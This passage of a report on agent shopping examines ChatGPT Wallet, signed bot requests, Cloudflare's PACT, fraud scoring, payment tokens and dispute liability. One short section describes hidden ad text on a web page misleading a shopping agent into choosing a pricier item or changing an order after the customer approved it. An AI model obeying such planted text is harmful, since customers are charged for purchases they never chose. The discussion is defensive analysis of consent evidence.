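If the dot used this protocol, its requests would carry the browsing tag while it compared grinders and the paying tag at checkout. The shop could let agents browse freely but require the paying tag on the payment page. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the dot could also pass on an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card already on file, if the customer consented. The shop could then recognize a returning customer and fill in part of the form. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*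 mentions additional signatures for recognizing the customer and for payment.

The agent's signature can't by itself prove that the agent "has the user's permission to act", although Visa presents it as proof. The agent signs with its own key, so the paying tag is only the operator's claim that its customer wants to pay. Visa's vetting of agents gives merchants a reason to trust that claim, and signed payment data can give them another. Mastercard's checklist for merchants has separate tests for the agent's signature, the link between the customer and an account, and the payment credentials.

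Signed requests appeal to merchants mainly because a company like Cloudflare can check them on the merchants' behalf. Forestell (2025) argues in *From bot to buyer* that the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa can't build a separate connection for every AI platform. But a filter built only for the IETF draft may ignore Visa's signatures, since the draft lets websites discard any signature without the `web-bot-auth` tag. An agent can avoid this problem by attaching two signatures to the same request. OpenAI's instructions for its cloud browser describe only Web Bot Auth, so merchants shouldn't count on receiving Visa's additional information from dots.

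In August 2026, Cloudflare announced cloudflare.pay, which combines a wallet for agents with an identity tool that lets merchants confirm an agent is acting for a customer, as Roberts (2026) reported in Fortune.

### Cloudflare's PACT proposal

On June 22, 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, a proposal backed by Google Chrome, Mozilla Firefox, Microsoft Edge and the e-commerce company Shopify. Unlike Web Bot Auth, which identifies the operator that signed a request, PACT would show a shop only that the visitor is within a usage limit, without identifying the customer, the agent or the operator.

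Mozilla (2026) explains that bots do most of their harm by acting in far greater numbers than people could. A website therefore doesn't need to know who a visitor is if it can limit how much each visitor does. The limit works only if visitors can't easily get new identities, so PACT ties it to something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number.

For the customer buying a grinder, it would work like this:

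1. A website that already knows the customer, such as a subscription service, gives the customer's browser some tokens. Mozilla calls this website an Anchor and the tokens Endorsements.
2. At the kitchen shop, the browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential, which contains a hidden counter. The shop, or a service that it shares with other websites, issues the Credential. It learns that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one.
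3. On later visits the browser presents the Credential. The shop checks that the counter is above a minimum and raises or lowers it according to the visitor's behavior. It can't read the exact value or link one visit to another.

An agent could carry its user's Credentials, which would leave the user accountable for the agent's behavior. This might suit an agent that runs in the user's browser, where the operator can't safely keep a private key. Alternatively, an operator such as OpenAI could act as an Anchor and vouch for its agents.

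PACT could also keep many customers' agents from looking like a single visitor. Web Bot Auth doesn't do this, because all signed requests from dots point to the same OpenAI directory. With PACT, each customer could have a separate limit.

PACT's privacy protections prevent the shop from knowing which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so the shop has to give all newcomers the same initial access. Mozilla expects shops to set this access at a level suited to the least reliable Anchor. PACT also provides no evidence that a customer approved a purchase.

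Cloudflare says in its announcement that the tokens prove "a human is in the loop", but Mozilla's design can't prove this, because a dot could present a valid Credential while its owner was asleep. The partners began sketching the design at a workshop in May 2026, and Mozilla says many details and a full privacy and security analysis are still to come.

### Who decides which agents get in

Anyone can publish a key directory and sign requests without asking permission, and Meunier and Major intended the protocol for small operators as well as large ones. But a shop that verifies an unknown developer's signature learns only a web address it doesn't recognize. Four major services already list OpenAI in their settings. A small developer has to get onto the same lists or persuade merchants one at a time, and a merchant has little reason to investigate an agent that might bring only a few customers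 a year. Visa's registry may help the small developers that join it, but it also lets Visa exclude others.

Meunier and Major's design partly resolves this concern. A small operator that keeps the same address can build a good record with each website it visits, even when it changes its keys. They also write that a missing signature is not evidence against a visitor, but they let each website decide how to treat unsigned requests.

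The security blog rud.is (2026) made a broader case against PACT the day after its announcement. It accepts that the cryptography is sound but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. It points out that Cloudflare hosts AI agents as well as protecting websites from them, and so has a commercial interest in which visitors count as legitimate. It also predicts that tokens will start as a convenience and gradually become a requirement, because as more visitors carry them, each website will have more reason to distrust visitors without them. Eventually, researchers, archives and users of unusual browsers will barely be able to get in. The blog also expects criminals to farm and sell tokens. The obvious defense is to tie tokens to approved hardware, but that would give device makers control over access to the web.

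Mozilla addresses several of these points. Each website would choose who manages its limits, and each manager would choose its Anchors, so a new Anchor wouldn't need a dominant company's approval. Encrypted statistics would show how much abuse comes through each Anchor, making new ones less risky to try. Subscriptions and accounts could replace hardware as the scarce resource. Visitors without tokens would get the same CAPTCHAs and login forms as today. Mozilla acknowledges that cautious websites might still accept only a few well-known Anchors and so create new gatekeepers.

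The CAPTCHA fallback is less useful to agents than to people, because agents can get stuck on CAPTCHAs. The prediction that tokens will become a requirement is untested because PACT isn't in use, but it seems plausible for checkouts, where a shop pays for the fraud it lets through. To keep tokens optional, rud.is calls for an explicit commitment that websites will never penalize visitors without them, plus an appeals process for anyone refused a token. A technical standard could include such a commitment but couldn't make merchants keep it.

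## How fraud filters score an order placed by an agent

When the dot submits the payment form, the shop has to decide whether the cardholder wants the order. A signed request doesn't settle this, because OpenAI signs for all its customers with the same key. The shop's fraud filter therefore estimates the risk from the details of the order and the outcomes of earlier orders.

### How a model turns an order into a probability

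The fraud filter uses some of the same technical data as the bot filter, such as the device and network address, and adds details of the sale. These include the customer's name and email, the billing and delivery addresses, and the age and past orders of the customer's account. It also considers how quickly the visitor reached the payment page and whether the card has a record of successful payments, failed attempts or disputes. Radar, the fraud filter from the payment provider Stripe, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under a tenth of a second, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. These include whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how many cards people have used from the same network address.

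A fraud model learns from past payments labeled fraudulent or legitimate, usually according to whether the cardholder later disputed the charge. Training adjusts the model to give high scores to combinations of signals that often preceded fraud, and the model then scores each new order the same way.

A few signals can greatly change the estimate. Stripe puts fraud at about 1 payment in 1,000, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 999. Suppose data-center addresses are 20 times as common among fraudulent orders as among legitimate ones (this multiplier and the next are invented). An order from a data center then has odds of 20 to 999, or about a 2% chance of fraud. If very fast checkouts are also five times as common among fraudulent orders, a fast order from a data center has odds of 100 to 999, or about 9%.

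This multiplication assumes that the two signals are independent, but with an agent both arise because software on a rented machine is doing the shopping. Nearly all agent orders might come from data centers and move quickly, so neither signal would help much in picking out the fraudulent ones. A model that considers each signal in the context of the others, as Stripe's does, can learn such exceptions, but it needs enough agent orders to train on.

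### The signals an agent changes

Three companies that sell fraud tools have described how agents alter these signals: Signifyd in *What is Agentic Commerce Fraud?*, Stripe in Sadanani's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, and the credit-scoring company FICO in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce*. None publishes measurements of how much each change raises a score. In the table, "described" means a vendor reports the change, and "inferred" means it follows from how agents and filters work.

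| Signal | With an agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The address belongs to a data center, often far from the billing and delivery addresses | Described by Signifyd |
| Cards per address | Many customers' cards may appear at one address | Inferred from shared cloud machines |
| Device | The customer's usual phone or laptop is absent | Described by Sadanani |
| Browsing history | Little or none of the customer's usual browsing | Described by Signifyd |
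| Speed | The agent may go from product to checkout in seconds | Described by Signifyd |
| Account history | The order often resembles a guest checkout | Described by Sadanani |
| Card history | A new payment token may look like a card nobody has used | Inferred |

Much of what the vendors describe concerns orders that an agent sends directly to the merchant's systems, without a browser session. A dot using ChatGPT Wallet instead visits the shop's website, so the filter receives a screen size, a device and a series of page views, all from OpenAI's machine. This could be worse for the customer than sending no browser data, because a filter can treat missing data as unknown but may count an unfamiliar device in a data center as evidence of fraud.

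The effect of the payment token is the hardest to predict. If a shop's filter looks up past orders by card number, a regular customer paying with a new token will appear to have none. Sadanani says a buyer who is new to one shop is probably not new to Stripe, which can use the history of the customer and payment method across its network. But Sadanani is describing Stripe's own tokens for agents, and Wallet's tokens come from the card networks. Whether each filter can link a Wallet token to the customer's earlier payments isn't public.

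Some useful signals stay the same when an agent places the order. The grinder still goes to the customer's home, under the customer's name, and probably with the same email address as before. A thief who wants the goods usually needs them sent somewhere else. A filter that gives enough weight to a familiar delivery address could therefore approve the order despite the unfamiliar device.

Missing signals can also help thieves. The Paypers, a payments trade site, describes a test in which Riskified looked for weaknesses in the protocol behind OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout. Jeff Otto, Riskified's marketing chief, said an order with a fake email address, the wrong billing address and a disguised location went through. This was a single test by a company that sells fraud checks, and Wallet works differently, but it suggests that a filter with poor data on agents can approve fraudulent orders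 as well as block legitimate ones.

### The approval cutoff

A merchant can profit from accepting doubtful orders if the good ones earn more than the bad ones cost. Let *p* be the probability that an order is fraudulent, *M* the profit if it is good and *L* the loss if it is fraudulent. The expected profit from approving it is

(1 − *p*)*M* − *pL*.

Declining earns nothing, so the merchant should approve when (1 − *p*)*M* is greater than *pL*. Adding *pM* to both sides gives *M* > *p*(*M* + *L*), so the merchant should approve when

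*p* < *M*/(*M* + *L*).

Two hypothetical shops each receive a $200 order. If the order is fraudulent, each shop would have to repay the $200 and would lose the goods and another $20 in fees and staff time.

| | Kitchen shop | Electronics shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the goods | $150 | $190 |
| Profit on a good order (*M*) | $50 | $10 |
| Loss on a fraudulent order (*L*) | $170 | $210 |
| Cutoff, *M*/(*M* + *L*) | 22.7% | 4.5% |
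| Expected profit at a 9.1% risk of fraud | $30 | −$10 |

The last row uses the risk estimate for the fast order from a data center. The kitchen shop should accept that order and the electronics shop should refuse it, even if both use the same model and trust it equally. The electronics shop needs 21 good orders to offset one fraudulent order, while the kitchen shop needs between three and four. If filters somewhat overestimate the risk of agents' orders, shops with thin margins will be the first to refuse them.

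The credit bureau Equifax illustrates the same point with a pizza shop and a ruby seller. In its model, the pizza shop should decline an order only when it is fairly confident of fraud, and using a standard statistical threshold of 0.5 would cost it 6% of its maximum possible profit. The ruby seller makes a few expensive sales, so each missed fraud costs it much more.

The simple formula leaves out some costs of both fraud and false declines. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* lists customer support, restocking and lower authorization rates among the indirect costs of fraud, all of which raise *L* and lower the cutoff. A false decline can lose a customer for good. Krauss (2026) reports in *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* that Roberta Del Monte Radford, who works on payment risk at Airbnb, warned that merchants often underestimate this cost. If a declined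 customer would have brought the electronics shop another $20 in later profit, the value of accepting a good order rises from $10 to $30. The cutoff becomes 30/240, or 12.5%, and the shop should accept the order it was going to refuse.

### How merchants set their thresholds

Most merchants choose settings in a fraud product rather than work out this formula for each order. In Stripe Radar, for example, the classic risk score runs from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 to 74 means elevated risk, and 75 or above means high risk, which Radar blocks, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Radar allows elevated-risk payments by default, though merchants on some plans can send them to review.

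Stripe's documentation calls this score a probability. If that is literally true, blocking at 75% would suit only a merchant that earns three times as much on a good order as it loses on a fraudulent one, which few shops do. It is probably safer to treat the score as a ranking and check how often past payments with each score turned out to be fraudulent.

Stripe is replacing the rule based on this score with settings that favor protection, revenue or a balance of the two. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that the company estimates the effect of a new setting from the merchant's last four months of payments. A merchant can also test a custom threshold on past payments before using it. If a shop chose a setting in early December 2026, almost none of its payments from those four months would be Wallet orders, so the estimate would be of little use for predicting how the setting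 treats them.

Thresholds can also change automatically. One optional Radar control blocks more of the payments it rates as elevated risk while a merchant appears to be under attack, then relaxes afterward. The same agent could therefore buy a grinder from a shop on Monday but be blocked on Tuesday because thieves had started testing cards there.

A merchant can also ask for more evidence before approving or refusing an order. Pincovski reports that Riskified's step in Spreedly lets merchants flag an order for verification as well as approve or decline it. Merchants using Radar can require 3D Secure for a chosen range of scores, according to Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*. With 3D Secure, the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity, usually in the background, but it may ask the customer to respond to a challenge if it sees something unusual. A person at a laptop can do so in a few seconds,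 but a dot probably can't unless the challenge reaches the customer's phone and the customer is paying attention.

Human review is the slower alternative. For the electronics shop's 9.1% order, a reviewer who cost $5 and was always right would turn an expected loss of $10 into a profit of about $4. Real reviewers make mistakes, and on an agent's order they see the same odd location and unfamiliar device that raised the model's fraud score.

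### Why an order can be accepted and then canceled

A merchant can review an order for fraud after the card has been charged. Stripe's documentation includes a sample payment with a score of 68 that the customer's bank approved but Radar placed in the merchant's review queue. The shop may already have confirmed such an order, but it hasn't shipped the goods. Stripe's *Ecommerce fraud prevention software* says such tools are meant to flag a suspicious order early enough to intervene before it ships.

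Signifyd gives an example that could easily happen with a dot. A customer has bought home goods from one retailer for years, usually after comparing several products. An AI assistant places the next order in a much shorter session, with no browsing, and the payment succeeds on the first attempt. The retailer's tools can't distinguish an agent from a thief, so they hold the order for review. Signifyd calls this case typical but doesn't say how often it happens.

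If the reviewer cancels the order, someone has to tell the customer. Sadanani says Stripe is still working with merchants and AI companies on cases where an agent confirms an order and an older system at the merchant then rejects it after a fraud check. The merchant may email the customer about the cancellation while the dot still reports a successful purchase. A customer who relies on the dot for updates may not notice the cancellation until after the delivery date.

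Shops also have fewer ways to recover a sale after declining an agent's order. In Stripe's *Beyond checkout*, a speaker from the payment company Klarna contrasts a declined agent order with an abandoned cart, where the merchant can email the shopper and try again. After a decline, an agent may go to another shop.

### How an issuer's decline differs

The merchant's filter and the issuer use different evidence. The merchant can see the basket, the delivery address and the visit to its website. The issuer generally sees the amount, the merchant and the account, but little about what happened on the website. Because the issuer knows the real card behind the token, a new token shouldn't hide the account's history from it, though it might hide that history from the merchant.

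The issuer also sets its own threshold. Stripe sells card issuers a separate fraud score and tells them that blocking more transactions reduces fraud but rejects more legitimate purchases. It recommends that they choose thresholds by testing them on their own data. A shop can't override the issuer's decision and can only ask the customer to try again, use another card or contact the bank.

FICO, whose customers include many banks, says few of them have a defined strategy for authenticating or monitoring agents' transactions. It also warns that speed is becoming a less useful sign of fraud, since an authorized agent can make hundreds of payments in seconds. That matters little for Wallet as long as customers have to approve every purchase.

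Customers often can't tell which party refused them. Swft, a small checkout company, shows the same "Your card was declined" message when the merchant's fraud threshold blocks an order, according to Swft's *Fraud & Risk Rules*. The customer may then call the bank, which may have no record of the purchase. In Stripe's sample of a blocked payment, the charge never went to the card network, so it never reached the bank. The merchant can see in its own records who refused the order, but a bot that reads only the message on the page would conclude that the card was the problem.

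A merchant that finds a good payment among its blocked ones can add it to an allow list in Radar, but this may not help much. It doesn't retry the payment, and it protects only future payments with the same payment method or email address. If each Wallet purchase uses a new card number, the email address may be the only part of the entry that matches later purchases.

### What the fraud companies do with agent orders

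OpenAI's partners Forter, Riskified, Sardine, Signifyd and Stripe published most of their material about agents before Wallet existed, so it shows their general methods better than their work with OpenAI.

Stripe relies on its network and on tokens that carry risk information. Krauss, who leads payments performance at the company, writes that Stripe's tokens for agents pass on the estimated likelihood of a fraudulent dispute, card testing, a stolen card and an issuer decline. Ashley, a furniture retailer that uses Stripe's tools to sell through agents, concluded that fixed rules wouldn't be enough. Kyle Dorcas, a product manager there, said fraud detection had to be part of the payment system.

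Riskified tries to identify the agent behind an order. According to PYMNTS's *Riskified and HUMAN Partner to Prevent Fraud by AI Shopping Agents*, in August 2025 it announced tools built with HUMAN Security, including AI Agent Intelligence, which lets merchants monitor orders from agents. Another tool, AI Agent Approve, lets an agent exchange information directly with Riskified's platform through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. An agent that uses it could give the filter information that the filter would otherwise have to guess, but nothing public shows that dots do this.

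Signifyd compares an agent's order with the customer's own habits and with similar orders at other merchants. It looks for what it calls behavioral drift, such as a sudden move to expensive goods or unfamiliar delivery addresses, and it links each order to any later cancellation, refund or dispute. It also offers merchants a financial guarantee against fraud it fails to catch, which gives it a reason to be careful about approvals, though it loses business if it declines too many good orders.

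Sardine's white paper *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce* divides fraud screening into three layers: verifying the user, verifying the agent and then deciding on the risk. It calls the second layer "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Forter's public instructions are the most specific to OpenAI, but they cover the earlier Agentic Commerce Protocol. In *Checkout & Payments*, Forter offers to run the fraud check and the payment for merchants that receive orders through that protocol. Wallet orders come through the ordinary checkout, so a merchant that set this up may still need a separate rule for them.

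### How often filters are wrong

No independent organization appears to have published an approval, fraud or false-decline rate for agent orders in 2025 or 2026. The available figures come from vendors and mostly cover all kinds of shoppers:

| Vendor figure | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud "near zero" (Sadanani) | Agent orders through Stripe's tools at large retailers | No number or comparison group |
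| 0.1% of legitimate payments wrongly blocked (Stripe) | All payments through Radar | From 2023, with few or no agents |
| Chargebacks down from 0.53% to 0.29% (Sardine) | One gift-card exchange, Raise | Not about agents |
| Manual reviews down from as much as 18% of orders to 0.25% (Sardine) | The same exchange | Not about agents |

The first figure is less impressive given that Stripe estimates fraud affects only about 1 in 1,000 payments of all kinds, which is already near zero. The early retailers, which include Coach and Kate Spade, may also have attracted few thieves. And a low fraud rate can't show that legitimate orders are getting through, because declining every agent's order would also reduce fraud on those orders to zero.

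Because fraud is rare, even Stripe's 0.1% error rate can account for a large share of blocked payments. Among a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would wrongly block 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraudulent payment, about half of the payments it blocked would be good. The error rate for agents could be several times higher without noticeably changing the overall figure, because agents place such a small share of orders.

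PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) shows that a model built for one merchant can greatly reduce manual review without an increase in chargebacks. Its figures don't show how many good orders the model declines. Raise sells gift cards, a favorite target for thieves, so another shop may see a different result.

False declines are hard to count for any kind of shopper. A refused order can't produce a chargeback, so the merchant can't use one to tell whether the order was fraudulent. Ravelin, another fraud-detection company, says there is no simple way to find the actual false-positive rate. Complaints reveal some false declines, but many customers shop elsewhere without complaining.

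### Learning from a few agent orders

The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to train a model on agent orders. FICO says that the datasets behind current models contain no data on customers who shop through agents and that nobody yet has a baseline for normal agent behavior. Many of Wallet's first orders also don't have a reliable label yet, because cardholders can take weeks or months to dispute a charge. Those labels will come with time, but if a filter declines most agent orders, it can be trained only on the results of the few it accepted, and nobody can tell from those results whether the others were good.

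One remedy is to approve a random sample of the orders the model would decline. In what appears to be a similar practice, Stripe alters the reported risk score for a small share of payments to measure its errors and collect data for new models.

Suppose the kitchen shop's filter would decline 500 agent orders, and the shop approves 50 of them at random. Months later, four have turned out to be fraudulent. The shop has lost $680 on those and earned $2,300 on the other 46. The fraud rate in the sample is 8%, but with so few orders the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. That whole range is below the shop's 22.7% cutoff, so the shop should start approving such orders. The electronics shop would have lost a net $380 on the same sample, but its 4.5% cutoff falls inside the range, so it still wouldn't know whether to approve them.

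The shop that most needs the information therefore pays the most for it, which is a good reason to share data. Fraud companies can combine orders from many merchants, as Stripe and Signifyd do, so no single shop has to finance the experiment. Merchants can also limit the cost by starting with a few suitable products, as Sadanani recommends. Sadanani's example is URBN, the owner of Urban Outfitters, which started with popular dresses and denim when it began selling through agents. Results from dresses may not apply to laptops, which are easier for a thief to resell.

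A fraud model can also use a customer's past activity. FICO offers one that learns each customer's sequence of activity and, according to the company, doesn't need an industry-wide definition of normal agent behavior. This seems most promising for a regular customer whose agent buys familiar things. It is less useful when both the customer and the agent are new to the filter.

Mistaken labels can undo some of this progress. If a merchant refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the email address and card to the merchant's default block lists and uses the report to improve its models. A reviewer who wrongly refunds a dot's order as fraudulent may therefore block the customer's next purchase, even if the customer places it personally.

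Early data can also lead a fraud model to underestimate later risk. Signifyd cites a Visa finding that dark-web posts mentioning AI agents rose by more than 450% in six months. The count doesn't measure attacks, and it may have started low, but thieves tend to follow new ways of paying. A model trained on the first few months of agent orders could rate them as almost always safe shortly before fraud increases.

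## How payment tokens and approval records show consent, and who pays in a dispute

A fraud filter has to estimate whether the cardholder wants an order. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI has good evidence of this because the customer has just approved the purchase. That evidence can prevent a false decline only if it reaches the shop, its payment provider or the issuer before they decide. It may matter again weeks later if the customer disputes the charge.

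### How a card network creates a token

Card networks have issued payment tokens for years, most visibly for phone wallets such as Apple Pay. The process usually has four steps:

1. A company that has registered with the network sends it the customer's real card number.
2. The network asks the issuer whether to allow a token for that card. The issuer may check with the customer first, for instance by texting a code.
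3. The network creates the substitute number, stores the link between the two numbers and sets limits on the token's use.
4. When a charge arrives, the network checks it against those limits before passing it to the issuer.

The limits can specify which company may use the token, at which merchant, for how much and for how long. A token for a $120 pair of shoes could work only at one shop, for up to $120 and for an hour. A thief who copied it from the shop's records the next day couldn't use it.

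Tight limits can also stop legitimate orders. If the shop adds $6 in tax after the customer approves the total, the charge exceeds the limit. If the shop charges the card only when the order ships, a one-hour token may have expired. A limit on merchant and amount can't catch a mistake in the order itself, such as the wrong shoe size, because the network doesn't normally receive that detail.

A phone wallet also sends a one-time code with each payment to show that the token came from the right device. Ordinary checkout forms have no field for that code, but a card network can get a similar effect by changing the security code that the buyer enters with the card number.

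Each party sees a different part of the purchase:

| | Shop | Payment provider | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real card number | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on the token | Usually no, though a charge may fail because of them | Usually no | Only if the network passes them on |
| Items and sizes | Yes | Only if the shop sends them | Rarely |
| That an agent is paying | From a signed request or other signs on the website | If the shop or network passes it on | If the network marks the token as an agent's |

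### What ChatGPT Wallet's tokens carry

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), a detailed summary of OpenAI's announcement, doesn't mention any merchant or amount limit on a Wallet token, or any marker identifying the buyer as an agent. The networks may still use such limits and markers without OpenAI advertising them. A network could easily set a tight limit, since it issues the token after the customer has approved a total.

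When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* described tokens that would work only for a specific agent, with spending caps and merchant restrictions set by the user. Global News reported that agents could use cards only at merchants approved by OpenAI. At launch, however, OpenAI described user-set spending limits as a future feature, and Newsroom America doesn't mention a list of approved merchants. The June reports are therefore weak evidence about the tokens that dots use now.

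OpenAI has used such limits before, in the protocol behind Instant Checkout, where each token had a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time. OpenAI could also send the payment provider its own risk assessment. A sample request published by Worldpay, a payment provider, includes a card-testing score of 10 and a recommendation to review the order manually. Wallet has no direct connection to the shop for sending this information.

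A Wallet token seems more likely than not to include a marker showing that an agent made the purchase, at least to the issuer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, says an issuer can't tell that an agent made a purchase unless the agent pays with an Agentic Token. Mastercard therefore doesn't let agents pay with cards that customers have saved in their shop accounts, even after logging in. American Express describes Wallet as the first integration with its own agent program. It would be odd for either network to leave out the marker, but neither has published what a Wallet token contains.

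### What the three networks and Google offer merchants

Visa, Mastercard and American Express all have programs for agent payments. They differ in how much they tell the shop about the customer's consent.

Visa says its Visa Intelligent Commerce program supplies tokens, agent identification and fraud monitoring for purchases made through OpenAI, within limits that the buyer sets. The Trusted Agent Protocol, which adds shopping information to signed requests, can also give the shop a signed ID token that proves who the customer is. The shop can check that the ID token belongs with the request, but the token doesn't prove that the customer approved the purchase.

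Mastercard Agent Pay sends a similar ID token. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it as open source in March 2026. It creates a tamper-evident record that links the customer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Each party can see only the parts it needs, so the issuer might confirm that the customer approved $120 without learning what they bought. Mastercard says the record can provide assurance at checkout and evidence in a dispute. The specification is only at version 0.1. Adyen and Checkout.com, two of OpenAI's payment partners, are among its backers, but that doesn't mean Wallet uses it.

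American Express released its Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE) kit in April 2026. Cardholders use the Amex app to link a card to a particular agent, and they can see every linked agent and pending purchase. The Intent Intelligence service records and checks what the customer intends to buy, then produces signals that merchants can use to validate the transaction. Because American Express is often both network and issuer, it could compare the approved purchase with the charge without asking another bank. It is therefore the best placed of the three to prevent a false decline at the issuer, but it still has to get its signals to the shop's fraud filter.

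Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) collects evidence of consent during the order process. In Google's September 2025 design, the shop first signs the cart, including the items and the price. The customer then signs the same cart on their own device, and the shop receives this signed mandate before it takes payment. If the customer won't be present for the purchase, they sign a mandate in advance with conditions the agent must follow, such as a maximum price. A separate mandate shows the card network and issuer that an agent is involved.

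| Program | Evidence of consent | Can the shop have it before deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Buyer's limits, signed request, ID token | It can have the identity evidence, which doesn't cover the items |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | ID token, plus Verifiable Intent where supported | Yes, if both the agent and the shop support Verifiable Intent |
| American Express ACE | Account link and checks of purchase intent | Yes, as signals, if the shop can receive them |
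| Google AP2 | Cart signed by shop and customer | Yes, if both sides support AP2 |

ChatGPT Wallet creates an approval record for each purchase, but neither Newsroom America nor Constantin describes how a shop could receive it at checkout. An ordinary payment form has no field for it. So the shop probably decides whether to accept the order without seeing the best evidence that the customer wants it.

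A mandate signed with the customer's own key lets a shop or bank confirm the approval without relying on OpenAI. OpenAI's own log is still useful, but OpenAI has an interest in any dispute over its agent's mistakes. The launch accounts don't make clear which kind of record Wallet creates.

### The wrong shoes

Suppose a customer asks the dot for a $120 pair of running shoes in size 10, approves the purchase, and receives size 9. The approval record and the shop's order together can show where the mistake happened.

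If both list size 9, the bot chose the wrong size and the customer didn't notice on the approval screen. The customer approved the purchase, although it wasn't what they had asked for. Proving that would take the original chat as well as the approval record.

If the approval record lists size 10 but the order lists size 9, the agent made the mistake after the customer approved the purchase. The record is clear evidence of the agent's error, but the shop still sent what was ordered. If both list size 10 and the customer received a different size, the shop packed the wrong box, and the agent has nothing to do with the dispute.

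All of this depends on the record including the size. OpenAI says customers review the items, total and card, but "items" might mean a full product description or just the name of the shoe. The token can't show which size the customer approved, because both sizes cost $120 at the same shop.

### Three other disputes

A thief who breaks into a customer's ChatGPT account still has to pass the fingerprint check before paying. If the thief gets past it, for instance by forcing the customer to unlock the phone, the record will show an approval that the customer didn't freely give. A more likely problem is that a thief opens a new ChatGPT account and adds someone else's card. The record would then correctly show that the account's owner approved the purchase, but it would be misleading because the cardholder didn't know about it. The useful evidence in that case is a record of whether the issuer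 confirmed the cardholder's identity when the thief added the card.

Hidden text on a web page can also mislead an agent. Mastercard advises shops to remove third-party ads from pages they show to agents, partly because an agent may mistake ad text for an instruction. If such text makes the dot put a more expensive pair in the cart, the customer can catch the change on the approval screen. If they approve it anyway, the record shows consent to that pair but not why the dot chose it. If the text changes the order after approval, the record and the order won't match. The record is least useful when the shop is fake, because the customer may have approved exactly what it offered.

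Approval records are most useful against a customer who falsely denies an order. Riskified describes a cardholder who calls the bank three weeks after a purchase to say they never bought the sneakers. The account might have been hacked, the card might have been stolen, or the customer might regret the purchase and want a refund. A record of a fingerprint check on the customer's usual phone, for those sneakers at that price, makes the last explanation much more likely. But the shop has to get the record from OpenAI before the deadline to contest the dispute.

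Other evidence that merchants use when customers falsely deny a purchase works less well with agents. Under a rule that Visa introduced in April 2023, a merchant can defeat a fraud claim by showing two earlier purchases on the same card that the customer didn't dispute. They must be at least 120 days old and share details with the disputed purchase, including either the network address or the device. If the customer made the earlier purchases at home, neither the address nor the device will match a dot in OpenAI's cloud. Wallet is also so new that, if the rule still has those terms, none of its own purchases can be old enough to count before mid-March 2027.

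### What US law gives the customer

Federal law limits how much of a loss the issuer can charge to the customer, and the card network's rules then determine whether the issuer can recover the money from the merchant.

For credit cards, the main federal rule is Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. A customer owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The rule clearly protects the owner of a stolen card. It probably doesn't cover the wrong shoes, because the customer authorized the dot to spend $120 at that shop, and the shop could reasonably assume the dot was allowed to choose a size.

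Regulation Z also lets customers dispute billing errors, which include the delivery of goods that differ from what the parties agreed. The customer has to write to the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the error. This works if the shop sent the wrong item, but less well if the bot ordered the wrong size, since the shop can reply that it delivered what it agreed to sell.

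Debit cards come under Regulation E, which gives customers less protection. If a customer gives someone their card or other means of access, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. A bank could argue that connecting a card to an agent is the same as giving it to a person.

Neither definition of unauthorized use mentions software agents. Both refer to a "person", which in these regulations includes companies, so a court could treat OpenAI as the person the customer authorized. It could also decide that an agent acting against clear instructions had no authority. Until a regulator or court settles this, a customer whose agent makes a mistake has weaker protection than one whose card was stolen.

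According to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), Wells Fargo told customers in November that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money. A bank can't use its terms to raise a credit-card customer's liability for unauthorized use above the legal limit. But it can cite such terms as evidence that the customer gave the agent authority, which is the point in dispute when an agent buys the wrong thing.

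### Whether the merchant or the issuer pays

Visa's and Mastercard's published dispute rules separate fraud claims from complaints about the goods, such as items that never arrived or didn't match the description. For an ordinary online purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss from fraud. The main exception is when the issuer has authenticated the cardholder, typically through 3D Secure. The issuer then usually bears the loss if the cardholder later claims fraud.

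Applied to the four disputes, those rules and the federal protections give roughly these results for a credit card:

| Dispute | Customer's position | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dot orders the wrong size | Weak claim against the issuer, so the shop's return policy matters most | Customer, unless the shop accepts a return or OpenAI pays |
| Thief uses a stolen card or account | Strong claim of unauthorized use | Merchant, or issuer if it authenticated the cardholder |
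| Hidden text misleads the dot | Strong if a fake shop sends nothing, weak if an honest shop delivers the order | The fake shop or its payment provider, or otherwise the customer |
| Customer falsely denies the order | No valid claim, but the issuer may believe the customer | Merchant, unless it can produce good evidence |

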